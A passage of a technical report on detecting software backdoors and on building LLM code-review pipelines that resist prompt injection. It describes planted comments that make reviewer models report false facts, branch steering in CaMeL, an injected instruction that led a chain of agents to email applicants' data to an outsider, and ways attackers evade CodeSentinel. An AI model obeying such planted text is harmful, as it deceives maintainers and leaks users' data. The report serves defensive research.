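Freund, a PostgreSQL database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by investigating its symptoms, not by reviewing the code. Remote logins were using a lot of processor time on some Debian Linux installations, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 without it. Freund at first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck. Few Linux distributions had adopted the affected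 versions by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-releases.

### Reading the compiled program

Building the library from an affected package brought the malicious code together in one compiled file. A reviewer of that file could see functions that were not visible in the source code. How widely a backdoor is spread therefore depends partly on the stage at which the program is divided into components.

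*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares two compiled versions of a program. A language model describes each changed function and rates how sensitive its behaviour is, for example whether it reads passwords or opens network connections. The model is also given summaries of any other changed functions that the function calls. Finally, a model uses the descriptions of the highest-rated functions to judge whether the update is malicious.

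Udeshi and colleagues tried this on XZ Utils 5.6.0, in which 79 functions differed from an earlier version. GPT-5 judged the update malicious whether it used its own descriptions of the functions or GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini judged it malicious from GPT-5's descriptions but benign from its own. GPT-5 described two of the new functions as unlike anything one would expect in liblzma. A reviewer can make that kind of judgement if it knows what a component is for. But the attack had been public for more than a year, so the models may have learned about it in training.

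The researchers also planted three kinds of malware in updates to six open-source projects. With its best settings, GPT-5 mini caught 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about four of the 98 clean updates. Three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious, but very few real updates are, so false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real finds in practice. Each piece of malware was in a single source file, so the test did not involve distributed backdoors.

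Finding backdoors without source code was still difficult for stronger models in early 2026. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, gave agents compiled programs to search. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the tests. Newer models have since overtaken it.

### Running the program to find existing backdoors

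A tester can also run the assembled program and watch what it does. Wherever its pieces are, a backdoor has to produce some effect when an attacker uses it. To affect anything outside itself, a program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file, starting another program or sending data. The limit on sealed reviewers doesn't apply here because the components are tested together, but the tester has to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

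Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, do this with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Their system, ROSA, looks for backdoors that are already in a program:

1. For one minute, the fuzzer collects inputs that represent the program's normal behaviour.
2. The fuzzer then runs for several hours. For each new input it keeps, ROSA finds the collected input that took the most similar path through the code.
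3. If the two inputs lead to different kinds of system calls, ROSA reports the new input, and a person checks it.

One example is `sudo`, a Unix tool that runs a command with another user's permissions after asking for a password. Wrong passwords should all produce an error message. If one of them makes `sudo` run the command, the system calls differ from those for other wrong passwords, and ROSA reports it.

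The researchers assembled 17 backdoors, seven of them real. A colleague who had not worked on ROSA planted most of the others. They ran ROSA ten times on each backdoor, for up to eight hours per run, and added ten runs with better starting inputs for one that it kept missing. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven reports per run, which took around two minutes each. ROSA failed only in the 24 runs where the fuzzer never triggered the backdoor.

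The backdoor that needed better starting inputs was in the web server of a Belkin router. ROSA missed it in all ten runs with standard inputs, but found it in seven of ten with inputs focused on web addresses. A clean result from ROSA is therefore less reliable when the fuzzer covers less of the program.

### Lily's two conditions

Hours of fuzzing and a handful of false alarms are acceptable in a one-off audit, but not for every code change. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) introduces Lily, which takes ten minutes per change. Lily can check each commit (a recorded change to the repository) or compare a new release with the previous one. Comparing releases can catch code that was never in the repository.

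Lily keeps the inputs that the fuzzer found interesting in earlier versions. When a new version arrives, it runs these saved inputs and records which sets of system calls they produce. It then fuzzes the new version and raises an alarm only if an input meets two conditions:

- **The behaviour is atypical.** The input produces a set of system calls that none of the saved inputs produces in the new version.
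- **The behaviour is new.** The same input does not produce that set of system calls in the previous version.

Suppose a programmer makes a server write every request to a log file. Lily ignores this new behaviour because the saved inputs now cause logging too, so it isn't atypical. Lily also ignores a rarely used export function that has existed for years, which might be atypical but isn't new. A hidden command that opens a shell is both new and atypical, because the old version had no such command and ordinary inputs do not open shells.

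Kokkonis and colleagues measured how much each condition contributes by running Lily 20 times on each of 432 harmless commits and 50 harmless releases. The table shows how many runs ended in a false alarm.

| Condition for an alarm | Commits (8,640 runs) | Releases (1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical behaviour only | 1,168 (14%) | 199 (20%) |
| New behaviour only | 902 (10%) | 581 (58%) |
| Both | 17 (0.2%) | 43 (4.3%) |

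At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, a project with 5,000 commits a year would get about ten false alarms. The observed false alarms were concentrated in a few changes. Of the 17 on commits, 12 came from four very large merges in the programming language PHP. Of the 43 on releases, 40 came from two releases of one sound library, which Lily flagged in every run. A maintainer could deal with those two releases once. The other 48 releases set off only three alarms in 960 runs.

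Lily also narrows down where to look. A real backdoor in vsFTPd, a file server, opened a shell with full control of the machine when given a certain username. The malicious release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files, and Lily's report reduced these to seven lines in one file. Across all 13 programs in the test, the reports averaged no more than 12 lines, even for releases that differed by about two million lines. If a backdoor's pieces are in different files, such a report could show a reviewer which lines to read together.

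### What the detection rates cover

Lily caught backdoored commits in 233 of 260 runs, or 90%, and backdoored releases in 828 of 1,000 runs, or 83%. It caught every backdoored change at least once in 20 tries.

The 260 runs involved only 13 backdoored commits, one for each program. Repeating each test 20 times shows how much the result depends on chance in the fuzzing, but not how Lily would do on other backdoors. Its rate for individual commits ranged from 65% to 100%. The 50 releases contained the same 13 backdoors in different versions of the programs, so they add little variety. Three of the 13 reproduce real attacks on PHP and the file servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD, and the other ten are synthetic.

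Lily was not tested on the XZ Utils backdoor. Its test backdoors come from the collection made for ROSA, and Kokkonis and colleagues had left XZ out. The XZ backdoor responds only to someone who holds the attacker's private key, so a fuzzer could not trigger it in any reasonable time. The Lily paper's conclusion that the tool would have prevented real incidents therefore refers to the attacks on PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd.

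The results also don't separate backdoors in one component from those spread over several. In the PHP attack, the attackers added a backdoor, removed it and added it again in separate commits. Lily caught each addition in 80% of runs and raised no false alarm on the removal. This doesn't test whether Lily can catch a backdoor that arrives in pieces, because the attackers added the same code both times. In principle, it should not matter which component a piece is in, because Lily monitors the whole program as it runs. If the pieces arrive separately, the change that completes the backdoor is the one that alters the program's behaviour.

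Because Lily and ROSA respond to what the program does, a planted comment cannot mislead them, but they can miss backdoors for other reasons. For the commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached about 32% of the changed lines on average, mainly because the projects' test set-ups did not cover the rest. Lily's detection rate also fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases when Kokkonis and colleagues added 100 inputs that set off the backdoor to its saved inputs. A stricter mode restored the original rates but raised false alarms to about 2.5% for commits and 18% for releases.

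Freund did not need to trigger the hidden access to find the XZ backdoor. The backdoor slowed every login, including failed ones, and that was enough to prompt an investigation. Lily compares kinds of system calls, not running times, so the half-second delay alone would not have raised an alarm.

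## How can reviewers' findings be combined without letting injections spread?

Tools such as Lily test the assembled program, so code comments cannot affect their results, but they find only the backdoors that their test inputs trigger. Any other way of finding a flaw that spans components has to combine facts from those components' files, which an attacker may have written.

Suppose an attacker wrote `storage.py` in the document service. The combiner can distinguish the flawed service from a repaired one only if its input changes when `load` gains an ownership check. That input therefore depends on the contents of `storage.py`, so the attacker has some influence over it.

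Every design has this conflict, but a design can limit which parts of a file influence the review. A component's author must be able to affect the review by changing what the code does. Ideally, comments would have no effect, because they don't change how the program runs.

### Instructions and false facts

A reviewer that has read planted text can pass on an instruction or a false fact. For example, the storage reviewer might write in its report that the combiner should approve `handler.py` without further checks, or that `load` checks ownership when it doesn't. An instruction works only if the combiner is a language model that reads the report as text, but a false fact works on any combiner, including an ordinary program, because it looks like every other entry in the report.

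A fixed format stops most injected instructions from spreading. If the storage reviewer can only answer yes or no to "does `load` check ownership?", it can't pass on an instruction. Constrained decoding can enforce the format, even on a completely deceived model, by blocking any word that would break it as the model writes. But the format doesn't stop false facts, because a deceived reviewer can still answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

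*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests attacks on models that write documents to a fixed schema. Some attacks make the model break the schema, which a program can detect by checking the document against it. Others make the model leave out information or replace true information with false. The same check can detect an omission only if the schema requires that field, and it can't detect a false value of the right type.

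In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that summarises a user's emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary. Their defence would stop the email from triggering other actions, but the colleague would still receive the empty summary. When they counted successful attacks, they left out those that only changed text without affecting the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. Leaving these out is reasonable for an assistant that can send mail and move money, but a code reviewer mostly produces text, so an attack on it can succeed completely without triggering any action.

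### What each type of output lets through

Costa and colleagues rank types of output by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries less than a choice from a fixed list, which carries less than free text. The table applies this ranking to a report on `storage.py` and adds a form with 20 questions.

| Output | Example | Most it can carry | What the combiner learns | What an attacker can pass on |
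|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Safe" | 1 bit | Whether the reviewer objects | A false verdict |
| One of 16 categories | "Missing permission check" | 4 bits | What kind of flaw the reviewer suspects | A false category |
| 20 yes-or-no facts | "`load` checks ownership: no" | 20 bits | Whether the answers conflict with those about other components | Any combination of false answers |
| 1,000 characters of text | A paragraph about `load` | Thousands of bits | Anything the reviewer mentions | False facts and instructions |

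A short form is enough to find the flaw in the document service if somebody thought to include a question about ownership, and it leaves no room for an injected instruction.

Function names are a weak point in such forms because an attacker can choose one that reads as an instruction. An ordinary program can avoid this by numbering all the functions in the project, so that the reviewer answers with numbers instead of names. With 500 functions, each answer carries about nine bits.

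If the combiner is a language model, the boundaries between forms are another weak point. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which untrusted text imitates the structure around it, for example by including a complete fake entry inside a data record. Text in the storage form's comment field could similarly imitate the end of that form and the start of a clean form for the handler. An ordinary program that receives each form separately can record which reviewer sent it, but a model that receives all the forms as one text may misattribute them.

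Capacity measures how much information an attacker can pass on, but not how much that information matters. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injection. This is sensible when the question is whether an email asks for a meeting. In code review, however, that answer may be the verdict, which is all the attacker wants to change.

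### CaMeL

A combiner that only applies fixed rules can be an ordinary program, but one that decides what to ask next probably has to be a language model. The CaMeL and FIDES systems let a model plan such work while they track untrusted data. Both build on the dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program before any untrusted text arrives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the code-then-execute pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a special interpreter then runs the program, records where each value came from and checks security rules before every tool call. Whenever the program needs to process untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model. An injection can change the values this model returns, but it can't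 add steps to the plan.

A plan for reviewing the document service might look like this:

```python
handler = review("handler.py", form)
storage = review("storage.py", form)

verdict = "no flaw found"
if handler.calls_load and not handler.checks_owner and not storage.checks_owner:
    verdict = "missing ownership check"
report(verdict)
```

Each call to `review` has a quarantined model read one file and fill in a form. Text planted in `storage.py` can make the storage reviewer enter `checks_owner = True`, and the program then reports that it found no flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because untrusted data selects one of the paths already in the plan. Their definition of security allows it. The planted text still can't make the program skip the handler or approve another component.

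Recording where values came from adds a protection that the plain dual-LLM pattern lacks. In one example in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, and the plan sends the reply. With CaMeL-style tags on the data, the same plan never sends it. But the paper finds that tags are not enough for every plan if they track only the data and not which branches the program takes.

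Peters-Gill and colleagues, citing Garby and colleagues, write that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a value's dependence on an untrusted condition, particularly when the program skips an assignment. The review plan above has this problem. A false answer from the storage reviewer makes the program skip the second assignment to `verdict`, which leaves the words "no flaw found" in place. Those words came from the trusted plan, so the interpreter could still treat them as trusted, even though the attacker's text kept them from being replaced.

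Follow-up questions can also spread an injection. Suppose the storage reviewer reports a suspicion, and the combiner starts a new agent to investigate the handler. If the combiner quotes the storage report in its request, the new agent receives text that the storage module's author influenced, in an instruction from its user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. A second agent put a summary of the details into a request to a third, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the details to an outside address. The researchers also proved that any hierarchy of two or more such agents can fail this way if one of their tools returns untrusted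 data and the agents can pass results from one call to the next.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planner reads the message, which must not depend on any tool's output. The planner can pass the variables around but can't see their contents. In code review, the message could be "check whether callers of the function in `target` check ownership", with the function's number in the variable `target`.

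In tests with 949 attacks per model, none succeeded against multi-CaMeL. On average, 0.2% succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so multi-CaMeL's design is better evidence of its security than these results.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Its planner chooses each step after the previous one, but untrusted results stay hidden in variables. Every piece of data has a label that records who may read it and whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. When the system makes new data `z` from `x` and `y`, it combines their labels:

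```
label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)
```

The operator `⊔` combines labels by keeping the stricter one in each respect, so anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. To learn what a variable contains, the planner can query a quarantined model for a restricted answer. It can also open the variable and read the text directly, but this makes the planner's whole context untrusted. FIDES then blocks consequential actions that require a trusted context, such as making a payment.

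A label can also list everyone who could have written the data. In code review, a maintainer could then see that a clean result for the handler depends partly on the storage module's author. But every fact about a component comes from its code, so the component's author is always on the list, and the label can't show whether a particular fact is true.

### What tracking costs

Both systems slow agents down and make them fail at some tasks. None of the published measurements comes from code review. Peters-Gill and colleagues published the most recent ones for CaMeL, using 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench and 97 office tasks from MultiAgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks that some of the models they tested completed without an attack.

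| Tasks and model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Maintenance, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| Maintenance, GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Office, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Office, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest for the strongest models. That is true of GPT-5.5 on the maintenance tasks, but GPT-5.5 lost about 20 percentage points on the office tasks, and Fable 5 lost about as much on maintenance. Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data, whereas an agent without CaMeL can add steps in response to results. This limitation would matter in code review, where one finding often determines what to look at next.

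Other accounts of CaMeL disagree. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark from which MultiAgentDojo derives. In *ToolFence* (2026), tasks took 81.7 seconds on average with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds with no defence. The last two papers propose rival defences, so their researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform well.

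FIDES seems less burdensome if a person would otherwise have to approve the agent's actions. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-5. They compared it with a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action, and with Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner information about the labels and rules.

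| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Someone usually approves a code change before a project merges it, so requiring approval at that point would add little work. The computing cost is harder to predict. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents per task, depending on the type of task, and Prudentia cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 computer-use tasks cost a total of $76 with FIDES and $5 with CaMeL. FIDES read 52 million tokens in that test, compared with 3 million for CaMeL. FIDES calls its planner again after every step, which probably explains much of the difference.

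Adding agents may also increase the overhead of enforcing information-flow rules. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) modelled networks of 5 to 20 agents. As the number of agents rose, the rules blocked a smaller amount of useful work, but the overhead grew. Both quantities were proxies calculated from a model, so they provide little guidance on how many reviewers a project should use.

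### Facts extracted by ordinary programs

The model that fills in a form can be fooled into entering false facts. For some questions, an ordinary program can supply the answer instead. A parser can list each component's functions, calls, imports and database queries, and an analyser such as CodeQL can trace data between them. Both ignore ordinary comments, so a sentence planted in one doesn't affect the result.

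In the document service, a parser can establish that `get_document` calls `load` and that the query in `load` has no condition on the document's owner. Deciding whether this is a flaw requires a rule about who may read which document. Maintainers could write the rule themselves, or a language model could look for suspicious patterns in the extracted facts. If the parser first replaces names and strings with numbers, the model could examine the structure of the whole program without reading any text the attacker wrote. PRGuard also uses an ordinary program to collect evidence, but it then shows the code itself to its models.

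Replacing function names with numbers also removes useful information. The label "function 212" doesn't show a model that the function is called `delete_account` and should have a permission check. Maintainers could restore some of this information by writing trusted descriptions of the most sensitive functions.

Injected instructions have no effect on a parser, but an attacker can still write code that the parser can't trace, such as code that looks up a function by name at runtime. The extractor should record such a call as "unknown", and the combiner should treat it as a call that might reach any function. If the extractor leaves the call out, its output will falsely imply that the call doesn't exist.

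### Removing text before a model reads the code

A less drastic approach is to show the model real code after removing the text most likely to carry an injection. Deleting all comments is simple and would remove the two misleading claims from the document service, but it would also remove honest explanations of what each component expects from the others. In some languages, deleting comments can also change the build. In Go, for example, a comment at the top of a file can determine which operating systems the file is compiled for. An attacker could still move the claim into a string or a function name such as `load_after_owner_check`.

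Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, try to remove only what is suspicious. Their tool, CodeSentinel, parses the code and collects its comments, strings and names, as well as conspicuous blocks of code with little connection to the rest of the program. It then applies up to three tests to each piece and stops once one of them flags it:

1. A program looks for known injection phrases, invisible characters and conspicuous code that the program hardly uses.
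2. A language model running locally measures how improbable the text is. This catches strings of near-gibberish that attackers have optimised by computer to steer a model.
3. The tool replaces the piece with something neutral and measures how much the local model's answer changes. If renaming one variable changes the answer from "safe" to "vulnerable", the original name was steering the model.

CodeSentinel removes or neutralises the flagged pieces in the copy that the reviewing model sees, and leaves the repository unchanged. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.1% to 7.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and from 24.1% to 8.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is a large improvement, but repeated attacks can still succeed. If each attempt independently has a 7.7% chance of success, an attacker has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in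 20 attempts.

The tool's detection score also fell from 0.82, where 1 is perfect, to 0.62 when attackers who knew how it worked planted several copies of the same trigger. Neutralising one copy hardly changed the model's answer because the others remained.

Cheng and colleagues state that CodeSentinel cleans one context at a time and doesn't fully handle reasoning across many files or triggers spread across them. The result with copied triggers suggests why spreading a trigger would help an attacker, since the third test looks for a single piece with a large effect.

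Another drawback of that test for security review is that legitimate evidence also changes a model's answer. The name `delete_account` should make a reviewer more worried about a missing permission check, so neutralising it could hide a real flaw. Cheng and colleagues measured side effects on code-writing tasks, where the share of correct solutions fell by 6.2 percentage points on one benchmark, but the effect on finding vulnerabilities could be quite different.

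### Proof for reassurances but not for alarms

An attacker who plants text in a component usually wants the component to look safe. A combiner can therefore accept warnings as they stand but accept a reassurance only after an ordinary program has confirmed it from the code. Until then, the combiner treats the component as unsafe.

Let `B_i` be the set of things component `i` can really do, and `C_i` the set of things the combiner assumes it can do. `C_i` starts with every possibility. The combiner removes one only after a checker has proved that the component can't do it. As a result:

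```
B_i ⊆ C_i        for every i, whatever the reviewers report
```

As with the worst-case method, the combiner then catches every flaw of the kinds the checker covers. Planted text can cause false alarms but can't suppress true ones.

A good way to compare this rule with the earlier plan is the test that Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) use on web-browsing agents in *SPIDES*. They let the attacker choose the output of any model that has read untrusted text, so the test of the design doesn't depend on how easily current models are fooled. Their system, which hides and labels data much as FIDES does, blocked every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of harmless tasks, depending on the model.

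Under the same test, the attacker fills in the document service's storage form and enters `checks_owner = True`, so the earlier plan finds no flaw. The new rule uses the guess-and-check method again, with the reviewer's answer as the guess. A checker looks for an owner condition in the database query, finds none, and rejects the claim, so the alarm stays. If a programmer repairs the query to read `WHERE id = ? AND owner = ?`, the checker confirms that the second value is `user`, and the combiner drops the alarm.

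A missing answer can wrongly suggest that the code is safe. If planted text makes the reviewer skip the question about ownership, the combiner has to treat the blank as "no". This is easy with a fixed set of questions, because the combiner can detect which answers are missing. If the reviewer only lists the flaws it suspects, the combiner can't tell when one has been left out.

The main drawback of this rule is false alarms. Programs rely on many properties that no checker can prove, and each one keeps an alarm active. An attacker can add more by planting text that makes a reviewer report dozens of dangers, hoping that the maintainers stop reading. If each reviewer can only make claims about its own component, the maintainers can trace a flood of warnings to the component that caused it and reject that component without sorting through every warning.

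No checker can verify some reassurances, such as a claim that company policy lets support staff read customers' documents. A person has to confirm these. A second language model could do so only from a trusted copy of the policy, because rereading the component would expose it to the same planted text.

### Overlapping groups of components

Each reviewer can read more than one component. Suppose a program has 40 components and a reviewer can read eight of them well. Five reviewers can then divide the program with no overlap. Each reviewer sees 28 pairs of components, for a total of 140. The program has 780 pairs, so for 82% of them, no reviewer reads both components.

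Covering every pair takes many more reviewers. Each component has 39 possible partners, and a reviewer that reads it sees seven of them, so at least six reviewers have to read it. That makes 240 readings for the 40 components. At eight readings per reviewer, the project needs at least 30 reviewers. The same reasoning, one level deeper, gives the minimum for flaws that involve three components. Mathematicians call this the Schönheim bound:

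```
pairs:      40/8 × ⌈39/7⌉               =  5 × 6   =  30
triples:    40/8 × ⌈39/7 × ⌈38/6⌉⌉      =  5 × 39  =  195
```

The brackets `⌈ ⌉` mean rounding up. These numbers are lower limits, so a real arrangement may need more. A simple way to cover all pairs is to sort the components into ten groups of four and give each reviewer two groups, which takes 45 reviewers. Covering all triples requires reading the whole program at least 39 times.

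A project could save most of this effort by using a call graph made by an ordinary program to cover only pairs that interact. But it would miss flaws whose evidence lies in unconnected code, such as the deletion handler that does check ownership.

The arrangement with 45 reviewers also limits the damage from planted text in a way that five separate reviewers do not. With five, the reviewer that reads a malicious component is also the only one that reads seven other components. With 45, nine reviewers read the malicious component, but 36 of the other components each have eight reviewers that never see it. As long as the combiner acts on an alarm from any one reviewer, those eight can still report flaws that don't involve the malicious component. The remaining three components are in the same group as the malicious one, so every reviewer that reads them also reads it. Maintainers could therefore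 group components by author, so that planted text mostly endangers the review of its own author's work.

Overlap doesn't help with flaws that involve the malicious component itself, because any reviewer that reads that component together with a second one also reads the planted text. Adding more reviewers increases the chance that one of them resists it, but reviewers that run on the same model are likely to fail together.

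### The designs compared

The table compares these designs, assuming in each case that the reviewers' isolation works as intended.

| Design | Flaws across components it can find | What text planted in one component can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed reviewers that return verdicts | Those that a worst-case rule flags in one component | The verdict on that component | One reading of the code, and many false alarms if the rules are strict |
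| Sealed reviewers with fixed forms and a program as combiner | Those that the questions cover | That form and any conclusion that relies on it | One reading, and the work of choosing the questions |
| The same, with proof for reassurances | Those that the questions and the checker cover | Extra alarms | A checker for each property, and more false alarms |
| Facts extracted by ordinary programs | Those that written rules describe | Nothing through comments, though code can evade the extractor | Little computing, but people have to write the rules |
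| Sealed reviewers with free-text summaries and a model as combiner | Any that the summaries happen to reveal | The combiner, and through it every verdict | One reading, plus the summaries |
| CaMeL or FIDES as combiner | Those that the planner asks about | Hidden values, and choices among permitted steps | Fewer completed tasks and more tokens; 13 times slower in one test of CaMeL |
| Overlapping groups that cover all pairs | Any between two components, if the reader notices | Every reviewer of that component, at least 6 of 30 | At least six readings of the code |
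| Focused reviewers | Any, if they open the right files | Every reviewer that opens the file | Depends on how much they read |
| One reviewer for the whole program | Any, if it notices | Every verdict | One reading, in a very long context |
| Running the assembled program, as Lily does | Backdoors that the test inputs trigger | Nothing through comments | About ten minutes per change |
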